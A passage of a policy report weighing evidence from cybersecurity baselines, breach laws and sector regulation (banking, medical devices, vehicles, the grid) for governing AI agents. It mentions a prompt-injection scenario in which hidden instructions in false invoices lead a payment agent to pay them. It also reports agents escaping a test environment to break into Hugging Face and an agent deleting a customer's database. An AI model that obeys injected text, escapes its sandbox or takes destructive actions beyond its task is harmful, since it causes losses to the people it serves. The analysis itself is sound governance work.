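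They conclude that how well a company implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, and that laws requiring specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. The first conclusion fits the evidence better than the second. None of the results they report compares companies under such a law with companies outside it. And in a survey of Israeli companies, those with six basic controls, including updates, strong passwords and two-factor login, were much less likely to have suffered an attack in the past year (42% compared with 80%).

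Most of these results are correlations, which can be misleading. For example, 69% of companies with multi-factor authentication paid a ransom after an attack, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help restore locked files, so the difference is probably because companies that use it also have better security in general, including ways to recover.

Company size, which also complicates the AI surveys, can matter far more than any security control. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains each managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding tens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

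Woods and Seymour's stated affiliations show that both work for Coalition, a cyber insurance company that produced one of the 18 studies. That could affect which evidence they trust. However, they mainly found more support for careful maintenance than for any product, so a commercial motive is less of a worry.

### ISO 27001 and the NIST framework

Risk-scaled AI frameworks are more like ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, than like Cyber Essentials. An organisation that follows ISO 27001 assesses its own risks and chooses controls to suit them, whereas Cyber Essentials, as Cooper points out, prescribes its controls and allows no substitutes.

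The best available comparison between the two comes from DSIT's survey, which included only 53 organisations with ISO 27001 certification but not Cyber Essentials. About 22 of them (42%) said they met only some of the five basic controls, so a formal process for managing risk can leave gaps in basic controls. Some of these organisations may have had good reasons, such as another measure that did the same job, and the survey didn't test whether they had more incidents than the rest.

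There is much more evidence on outcomes for individual controls than for ISO 27001 certification or the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary American guide to organising security work. Woods and Seymour report no result for either framework. The NIST framework is especially hard to study because NIST doesn't certify anyone, so researchers have to rely on companies to report how closely they follow it, if at all.

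Even a good list of adopters would not remove selection bias. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that simple statistical comparisons of security and harm can produce spurious results. Banks, for example, invest heavily in security but still suffer many attacks because criminals target them more.

### Laws that started at different times

American laws on data breaches allow a stronger test. These laws require companies to tell people when someone has stolen or exposed their personal information, and the states adopted them in different years. Researchers can therefore compare a state that already has the law with others that don't have it yet. Here is an example with invented numbers of identity theft reports per 100,000 people:

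| | 2004 | 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that adopted the law in 2005 | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| State that had not yet adopted it | 80 | 100 | +20 |

Reports rose by 10 in the state with the law and by 20 in the state without it, so the law's estimated effect is a reduction of 10. The states can start at different levels, as long as reports would have changed by the same amount in both without the law. That assumption fails if, for example, states pass the law because identity theft has begun to surge. With many states and many dates, a local event in one state is less likely to distort the overall result.

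Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, applied this idea to reports collected by the US Federal Trade Commission. An early draft, which does not give their final estimate, found no statistically significant effect, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*. The draft's explanation was that most identity theft had other causes, such as lost wallets, so even a law that worked well against breaches might barely change the total. If breaches caused 35% of thefts and the law prevented a fifth of those, the total would fall by only 7%. A study of an AI framework could miss a real benefit in the same way if it counted AI failures that the framework doesn't address.

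*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, a later study by Kesari, separated the laws by what they required. It used synthetic control, which compares a state that adopted a law with a weighted average of states without one that closely tracked it before adoption. Basic requirements to notify people had small effects, but requiring companies to notify state regulators as well reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%.

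Kesari's most relevant finding for risk-scaled frameworks is that notification laws that didn't exempt low-risk breaches raised identity theft reports by 4%. This is some of the only evidence in which a duty that varies with risk did better than one that applied to everything. One possible reason is that people who receive many trivial warnings start to ignore them, much as users do with approval requests. Another is that the extra warnings led more people to check their accounts and report thefts they would have missed, in which case theft itself didn't rise. The result also concerns when to notify people after a breach, which is very different from choosing controls for an agent.

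*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the question of whether these laws work as "far from settled", about two decades after the first ones. The laws have clearly helped research, though, because many academic studies of breaches depend on the public records they created. A duty to report AI incidents could provide similar records for research on AI agents.

The EU's AI Act may offer a weak version of the same test, because its high-risk duties will apply to listed uses eight months before they apply to AI inside regulated products. Researchers could compare incident rates in the two groups during those months, but only if someone starts counting incidents and systems in use well before then. The two groups also differ in many ways besides when the duties start.

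### Does a fixed baseline do as well as scaling?

Nearly all the evidence on Cyber Essentials compares organisations that have the five controls with organisations that may not. None of it compares the scheme with a scaled alternative of similar cost, so it can't show which is better. It does help answer the narrower question of how much a baseline can achieve.

The attacks that inspired the scheme were by capable attackers on large organisations, yet basic controls would have stopped them. A company might therefore prevent more harm by getting the basics right on every system than by adding sophisticated protection to a few. The gaps among ISO 27001 holders also support this.

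In the breaches that Badva and colleagues studied, organisations often needed monitoring, backups or encryption once attackers got further into a network, and the scheme leaves these out. An organisation with more to lose has more reason to pay for them. Large organisations can have trouble following fixed rules on every device, so the NCSC has tested an alternative route, Pathways, for those that can show equivalent protection by other means. Pathways changes how an organisation meets the standard but doesn't demand more from those that could do more harm.

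Software updates are a better case for scaling. Woods and Seymour argue that a rule to fix every flaw within a set number of days would waste effort, because attackers never use about 95% of them. The US government instead publishes a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, so that companies can fix those first. Woods and Seymour think such public support may partly explain why prompt updating works so well, although they don't test this.

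Using the list means scaling by the likelihood of an attack, which the Cloud Security Alliance's risk score leaves out. If confirmed, the list's success would support keeping a similar public record of which agent weaknesses attackers actually use, but it wouldn't support the score.

### What carries over to AI agents

An agent runs on ordinary software, so the older controls still apply to everything around the model. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through flaws in an internal service for installing software, and updates and secure configuration are meant to reduce such flaws. Limiting accounts also applies to agents almost unchanged, and experiments on agents found that access limits held up better than filters. For an agent, reducing the attack surface means removing tools and connections it doesn't need. The retailer could disconnect its refund agent from the marketing database,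 for example, which would leave an attacker with less to reach.

This evidence applies poorly to prompt injection. Updates work because a software maker can find a specific mistake, fix it and send the fix to everyone, but prompt injection doesn't come from a single mistake. The closest match in the older evidence is the small group of flaws that Such and colleagues classed as impossible to mitigate because they were inherent in a product. They advised avoiding those products altogether. A company that wants to use agents can't follow that advice, so it has to limit what a manipulated agent could do.

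Agents can also cause harm without any attacker. Cyber Essentials is designed to stop outsiders who break in over the internet with publicly available tools, and the 2015 test excluded insiders. The Replit agent that deleted a customer's database was more like an insider, because it used a valid credential it already had. A firewall or an update wouldn't have prevented the deletion. Restricting the agent's access might have, but only if someone had noticed that its task didn't require live data.

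Certification may transfer less well than the controls. A Cyber Essentials certificate lasts a year. That is reasonable for firewalls and user accounts if staff maintain them, but a model update can change an agent's behaviour overnight without changing any answer on the questionnaire.

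## Comparison with sector-specific rules

Unlike the organisations behind voluntary schemes, sector regulators can demand incident reports, fine companies and sometimes keep a product off the market. The rules for banking, medical devices, road vehicles and electricity all sort systems into classes, but they differ on what determines the class and who assigns it.

### Banking

American bank regulators have long expected banks to check their models, the quantitative methods they use for work such as estimating loan losses. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the guidance in use since 2011 with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bases oversight on a model's materiality. The bank judges materiality itself, from the model's exposure (how much of the bank's business depends on the output) and its purpose, such as meeting a regulatory requirement.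 The bank may do little more than list and monitor an immaterial model, but a material one needs testing and criticism from experts with enough independence and standing to force changes. Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can use one before validating it if it adds limits or closer monitoring.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and refers banks to their general governance practices. A bank therefore has detailed advice on validating a statistical model but almost none on an agent that can send money. Meanwhile, Quartz (2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase planned to deploy agents that can work for hours without human involvement. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces a future request for information on how banks use such systems.

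In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the US government's new term for AI. The framework suggests that a bank's controls could get stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may base its ratings on those consequences, how much agency it has delegated and human oversight, and needn't consider how sophisticated the technology is. The OCC (2026) points out that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents.

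This is close to the reasoning behind the Cloud Security Alliance's risk score, but it isn't mandatory. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the document. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes nearly every step as something a bank "may" do, including assessing each use before deployment and again after a material change. Regulators also won't criticise a bank for ignoring the model-risk guidance, though they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or broken laws.

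A new rule has also made it harder for examiners to formally criticize banks, according to *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that regulators want examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of process and documentation. An examiner who finds that a bank keeps poor logs of its payment agent's work may therefore struggle to force a change before money goes missing. State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). Harker (2026) is less alarmed, and argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

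American banks must tell their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident has materially disrupted their business or is reasonably likely to do so.

The EU is stricter. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial businesses since January 2025. The heaviest duties concern "critical or important functions", which each company identifies for itself. Regulators, however, choose which companies must hire testers to attack their live systems at least every three years. A company must send a first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it. National authorities set the penalties. DORA has no tier for autonomy, so the rules for an AI agent are the same as for other technology, and the company's duties depend on the function the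 agent supports.

DORA has already produced an incident rate, which AI frameworks have not. According to ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026), companies reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025, or 0.18 per company covered, which implies nearly 19,000 companies. Only 10% of the incidents concerned cybersecurity, or about 18 per 1,000 companies. Most incidents came from system failures and outside events.

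The rate is still rough because it counts a huge bank and a small broker as one company each, and because a single shared failure can generate many reports. nocash.ro gives the example of the February 2025 outage of TARGET2, a European payment system, which helped push that month above the average of 282 incidents. According to GRC Report's *DORA's First Incident Report Reveals a Financial System Tied Together*, the regulators warn against concluding that banks and payment companies are unusually vulnerable just because they filed the most reports. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that reporting practices vary across the EU. If reporting improves, the 2026 count could rise even if DORA is working. There is no count from before the law, so nobody can yet say whether it reduced incidents.

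The best evidence that bank supervision changes behaviour concerns financial risk. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) examines what happened after the office that supervised savings institutions in Texas and four other states moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Most of its examiners didn't go with it, and institutions in those states then took more risks than comparable ones elsewhere. Since the written rules hadn't changed, the difference came from how closely examiners watched. If the same is true of AI agents, the OCC's choice of when to intervene may matter more than how its framework defines the tiers.

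Evidence on technology is weaker. In a speech, the OCC (2024) partly credited supervision for banks' resilience in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The regulator was judging its own work. To show that supervision helped, it would need to compare banks with CrowdStrike customers that had no such supervision.

### Medical devices

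The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and intended use. Tongue depressors are in Class I, most infusion pumps in Class II and implanted pacemakers in Class III. Makers can sell most Class I devices without a review. For a typical Class II device, they must show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices need full approval, usually with clinical evidence.

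The FDA sets the risk class for each type of medical device, so a device maker can't choose the class as a company that scores its own agent can. A new type of device goes into Class III, the strictest, unless the maker persuades the agency that it belongs in a lower one. Having the agency decide removes much of the incentive to settle doubtful cases in favour of the cheaper rating. It also takes time and expert staff, which might be hard to provide for agents that companies build in a few hours.

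Clinical safety requirements for medical devices scale with risk, but Congress set the same basic security duties for Class II and Class III devices. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has covered devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A maker that applies to sell one must submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws after sale, a list of its software components, and evidence of processes that keep the device secure. The FDA's guidance asks for more documentation where the security risk is greater.

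Device makers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. The limit is five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks the security material, send warning letters, seize products and go to court.

Recalls provide some evidence on the classes. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) covers 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices that could have caused serious harm or death. Makers had put 80 of these devices on the market by showing equivalence and 21 through full approval. The serious recall rate per device was probably higher among fully approved devices, though, because the FDA clears thousands of devices a year through the equivalence route and fully approves only a few dozen.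 A higher rate wouldn't show that full approval fails, because the most dangerous devices have to go through it.

A high risk class also didn't guarantee good security before the new law. In 2017 the FDA announced a software fix for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States because an attacker within radio range could have changed their settings. There were no known cases of harm. Researchers could test whether section 524B helps by comparing similar devices that makers submitted shortly before and after March 2023, counting the serious flaws found in each group and measuring how long makers took to fix them. They would need to correct for the new law making companies look harder for flaws.

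### Road vehicles

In SAE J3016, the driving-automation standard that Reavis adapted for AI agents, a Level 2 car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no driver within limits such as a mapped part of a city. The manufacturer assigns the level by what it designed the system to do.

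Reavis presents the SAE levels as a model of proportionate governance, in which controls "scale with the autonomy level". But J3016 only classifies cars, and a car can meet the definition of Level 4 whether its brakes and security are good or bad. Any duties come from laws that refer to the levels. Under American federal law, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, and no approval is needed before sale. Those standards cover matters such as brakes and airbags, but not how well software drives. California also requires permits for testing and operating driverless cars. For cybersecurity, the EU and Japan apply a United Nations regulation that requires carmakers to have an audited security process before they can get a new type of car approved. It covers ordinary cars whatever their SAE level.

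The main federal duty that uses the automation levels is crash reporting. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving systems at Level 2 or higher. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* explains that the duty applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. This prevents a manufacturer from leaving out a crash because the software handed control back at the last moment.

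NHTSA narrowed the crash-reporting duty for Level 2 cars from 16 June 2025, according to a filing by the Department of Transportation. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* explains that companies no longer have to report a crash only because the car needed a tow. They must still report it if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or the car hits a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. The number of Level 2 reports could therefore have fallen after that date without the cars getting safer.

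Companies that don't report crashes can be fined almost $28,000 per violation per day. In 2024 Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, agreed to pay $1.5 million because its crash reports had omitted that one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. California had already suspended the company's permits. An AI company that leaves an embarrassing detail out of a voluntary incident report risks much less.

The clearest evidence that vehicle rules save lives comes from older technology. Kahane (2015), in a study for NHTSA, estimated that safety technologies such as seat belts and airbags saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Kahane estimated how much each technology reduced deaths, mostly by comparing crash records for vehicles with and without it, then calculated how many people would have died if vehicles had none of them. The total includes technologies that carmakers introduced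 before the law required them, so it's an upper limit on what the rules achieved.

### Crashes per mile

NHTSA's first reports show the limits of counting incidents. Between July 2021 and May 2022, companies reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems, and 273 of them involved Teslas. But Tesla had an unusually large number of such cars on the road, and its cars sent crash data to the company automatically, while some competitors relied on customers to report crashes. NHTSA's reporting order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from these figures.

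Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its mileage. Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles*, combined that distance with the crashes Waymo had reported to NHTSA:

| | Crashes with an injury, per million miles | Crashes reported to the police, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, no human driver | 0.41 | 2.1 |
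| Human drivers in the same areas | 2.78 | 4.85 |
| Difference | 85% lower | 57% lower |

To turn a list of crashes into this table, Kusano and colleagues needed the distance driven, the same definition of a crash for Waymo and human drivers, and a comparison group in similar conditions. The definition was the hardest part because Waymo has to report even minor crashes, while people often don't report theirs. The researchers therefore adjusted the human figures for missing reports. They also needed a lot of driving. A rate of 0.41 per million miles over 7.1 million miles means only about three injury crashes, and a fourth would have cut the difference from 85% to about 80%. In a 2025 update covering 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check its crashes against the reports it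 files with the government.

For the retailer's refund agent, refunds handled would correspond to miles, and the employees who used to do the work would correspond to human drivers. Few companies know how often those employees made mistakes.

These figures measure safety, not security. A crash rate helps predict future crashes because most crashes happen one at a time and for similar reasons. But an attacker who took over a fleet could make hundreds of cars crash on the same day, after millions of miles without any sign of a problem. An agent's low error rate is equally poor evidence of how it would respond to a clever prompt injection.

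### Electricity

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding security standards, known as CIP, for the companies that run the high-voltage grid. Owners must rate their computer systems as high, medium or low impact, using criteria that are mostly fixed. For example, systems at a control centre that balances supply and demand for at least 3,000 megawatts of generation are high-impact. A system that could disrupt at least 1,500 megawatts at one power plant within 15 minutes is medium-impact. Systems that meet none of the criteria are low-impact.

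Two engineers who rate the same power plant should therefore get the same answer, which isn't true of the Cloud Security Alliance's risk score. Owners can game a fixed limit, sometimes with useful results. An owner can keep a large plant in the low tier by dividing its controls so that no single system reaches 1,500 megawatts. If the systems really are separate, an attacker who takes over one of them can then do less damage, whereas splitting the retailer's refund agent in two gave no such protection.

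The CIP ratings don't depend on the likelihood of an attack or on autonomy. Software that advises an operator and an agent that opens circuit breakers by itself would get the same rating if misuse of either could affect the same amount of power that quickly. High-impact and medium-impact systems need strict access control, monitoring and prompt updates, and owners must check a new high-impact device for vulnerabilities before connecting it. Owners of low-impact systems have far fewer duties.

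An incident in March 2019 exposed a weakness of this arrangement. An attacker used a known flaw to make an American power company's firewalls restart repeatedly for about ten hours. The company's operators lost contact with several generating sites for up to five minutes at a time, though no customer lost power. An update that fixed the flaw was already available, but the systems were low-impact, and the standards required prompt updates only in the higher tiers. Because attackers can also hit many low-impact sites at once, a 2022 NERC review recommended additional controls for all low-impact systems, in effect raising the baseline.

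Grid companies must report serious cyber incidents within an hour of identifying them, and attempts to break into their more important systems by the end of the next day. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. In 2019 NERC fined one utility $10 million for 127 violations.

Companies must report attempted attacks because the earlier reporting rule produced almost no reports. It covered only attacks that disrupted or compromised a task the grid depends on, and companies reported none for 2015 and 2016. In 2016 alone, a federal response team dealt with 59 cyber incidents in the energy sector. That sector also includes oil and gas, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap was large enough that federal regulators ordered a broader definition of a reportable incident in 2018. The zeros reflected the narrow definition, so they weren't evidence that the standards worked.

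No cyberattack is known to have caused a large blackout in North America. The grid's security standards may have contributed to this, but such attacks are rare everywhere. The best-known one cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, during a conflict with Russia, so it is a poor comparison for North America. If the expected number of such blackouts is close to zero with or without the standards, counting them can't show whether the standards work. Counts of attempted and partly successful attacks would be more useful, if companies detect them equally well.

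### The case for each approach

| Rules | What sets the tier | Who assigns it | Needed before use | Reports | After a breach of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model-risk guidance | Exposure and purpose | The bank | Usually validation | None under the guidance | Action only for unsafe practices or broken laws |
| DORA | Importance of the function | Mostly the company | Risk assessment and testing | First report within 4 to 24 hours | National penalties |
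| US medical devices | Risk and intended use | The FDA | Nothing, equivalence or full approval, plus security documents for connected devices | Usually within 30 days | Refusal, seizure or court action |
| US road vehicles | SAE level, for reporting | The manufacturer | Self-certification, plus permits in some states | Listed crashes | Fines, recalls and loss of permits |
| North American grid | Impact on power supply | The owner, by fixed criteria | Controls for the tier | Serious incidents within an hour | Fines |
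| Voluntary AI frameworks | Autonomy, scope of action and impact, in various mixtures | The company | Controls for the tier | Usually none | Usually nothing |

Sector regulators can define harm precisely, as an injury, a failed payment system or a loss of 1,500 megawatts, which makes it easier to count than cases of an agent "exceeding its authority". Their power to punish companies that don't report incidents matters just as much. The public knows of 3,383 major incidents at European financial companies because the law required reports, but there is no known count of how many agents went wrong at European retailers.

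General frameworks have the advantage when several industries use the same agent. A hospital, a bank and a power company could all use one coding agent, with the same weakness to prompt injection. If each regulator wrote separate rules for it, its maker would have to prove the same thing three times. Other agents fall outside every sector. For example, no industry regulator was responsible for inspecting the test environment of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

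Publishers of general frameworks can also revise them faster. IMDA released its framework for agents in January 2026 and updated it in May to cover groups of agents and changes to a running system. American bank regulators kept their model-risk guidance for 15 years, and the replacement left agents out. But regulators aren't always slow, as NHTSA has amended its crash-reporting order three times since 2021, and the OCC expects to update its AI framework regularly. A fast revision may also be a bad one, since nobody tests new versions of these frameworks against incident rates before publishing them.

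An official tier carries a further risk because everyone relies on it at once. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) recalls that regulators and investors in the early 2000s treated every investment with an AAA credit rating as low-risk, whether it was corporate debt or a complicated bundle of mortgages. Similarly, if a regulator puts a whole type of agent in the wrong tier, every bank could under-protect it in the same way, whereas errors may partly cancel out when each bank assesses its own payment agents.

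### A payment agent at a bank

Suppose a large American bank with a subsidiary in Ireland offers business customers an agent that pays their suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, matches each one to an order and pays up to $10,000 by itself. An employee must approve anything larger.

General frameworks treat this agent as a demanding case. It acts alone within limits, so it is at Level 3 on Reavis's scale. An assessor using the Cloud Security Alliance's score might rate it 3 for criticality, 2 for autonomy, 3 for permissions and 3 for impact, which multiply to 54, the same score as the alliance's example of a high-risk system. It would then need nearly every control in the alliance's catalogue. IMDA's framework recommends a person's approval for payments above a set amount, which the bank already requires. The Australian Signals Directorate would advise against the project.

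In the United States, the model-risk guidance applies to the statistical model that the bank probably uses to score each payment for fraud, so the bank would normally validate that model before use. The guidance doesn't cover the agent that makes the payments. An OCC examiner can still ask about the agent, and will probably treat it as a high-consequence use, but the framework doesn't require the bank to have prepared an answer.

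The bank would remain responsible even if it bought the agent from a supplier. Regulators proposed new guidance on suppliers in September 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking work. The proposal isn't final, and regulators have extended the comment period. In Ireland, DORA already requires the subsidiary to keep a register of its technology suppliers, put specific terms in their contracts and plan for the failure of any that support an important function.

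Much of this work overlaps. Keeping the agent out of unrelated accounts and logging every payment would both count under the alliance's catalogue, DORA and the OCC's framework. A sensible bank would build each control once and record which rules it satisfies.

General frameworks and sector-specific rules can conflict when something goes wrong. Several general frameworks recommend stopping an agent automatically when it behaves strangely. If the agent handles most of the bank's supplier payments, stopping it could leave thousands of businesses unpaid, and the interruption might itself be a major incident under DORA. The bank can reconcile the two by keeping a slower process ready, such as having employees pay the most urgent invoices by hand, but it needs enough trained people to do this. Detailed logs cause a milder conflict, because investigators want every email the agent read, while privacy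 rules require the bank to keep as little personal data as possible and delete it on time.

The rules also differ in how they classify the same incident. For example, an attacker might send 40 false invoices for $9,500 each, with hidden instructions that tell a bank's AI agent to treat them as already matched to an order. If the agent pays them all before an employee notices, the bank loses $380,000.

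- **Under the definition used so far,** this is a security incident, because someone attacked an AI system. A company could log it as one incident or as 40.
- **Under the US government's ten practices for advanced agents,** it probably isn't an incident, because the agent followed an attacker's instructions.
- **Under the American 36-hour rule,** the bank probably doesn't have to tell its regulator, because the loss is too small to disrupt a large bank.
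- **Under DORA,** if the subsidiary ran the agent, the loss would exceed the €100,000 threshold for costs. The subsidiary would normally need to meet another threshold as well, such as the number of customers affected. If regulators treated the hidden instructions as unauthorised access to its systems, that alone could make the incident major.

The bank could report between 0 and 40 incidents, depending on the rule. A study comparing its American and Irish operations might conclude that one was much safer when only the reporting differed.

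All 40 payments were also within the $10,000 limit. A daily limit on the total, or a rule that the agent can pay only suppliers an employee has already confirmed, would have prevented most of the loss. Both kinds of framework allow such limits, but neither specifies an amount.

The largest gap concerns agents the bank doesn't own. A customer might use a personal agent that logs in to the bank's website and makes payments. The bank would see a valid login and might not know an agent was using it. General frameworks mostly address the organisation that runs an agent, but here the customer runs it. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework mentions outside agents that use a bank's channels only as something the bank's plans for handling failures may cover.

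European payment law gives payment companies more freedom when their measured fraud rates are lower. Customers normally have to prove their identity in two ways before they pay online, but a company can skip this step for low-risk card payments of up to €100 if fraud is no more than 0.13% of their value, up to €250 at 0.06% and up to €500 at 0.01%. It loses the exemption if its fraud rate stays too high for two quarters in a row.

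There is some evidence that the identity check itself works. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that the share of card payments lost to fraud was about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the check may not apply. But those payments also differ in other ways. The figure also doesn't show whether the scaled exemptions do better than checking every payment.

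The bank could use the same method for its agent, raising the $10,000 limit only after the measured rate of bad payments had stayed low and lowering it if the rate rose. This would replace an assessor's guess with a measurement, but it requires a great many payments. If the agent makes 5,000 payments a quarter and one in 10,000 goes wrong, the bank should expect about one error every two quarters, so a quarter with no errors would be weak evidence for raising the limit.
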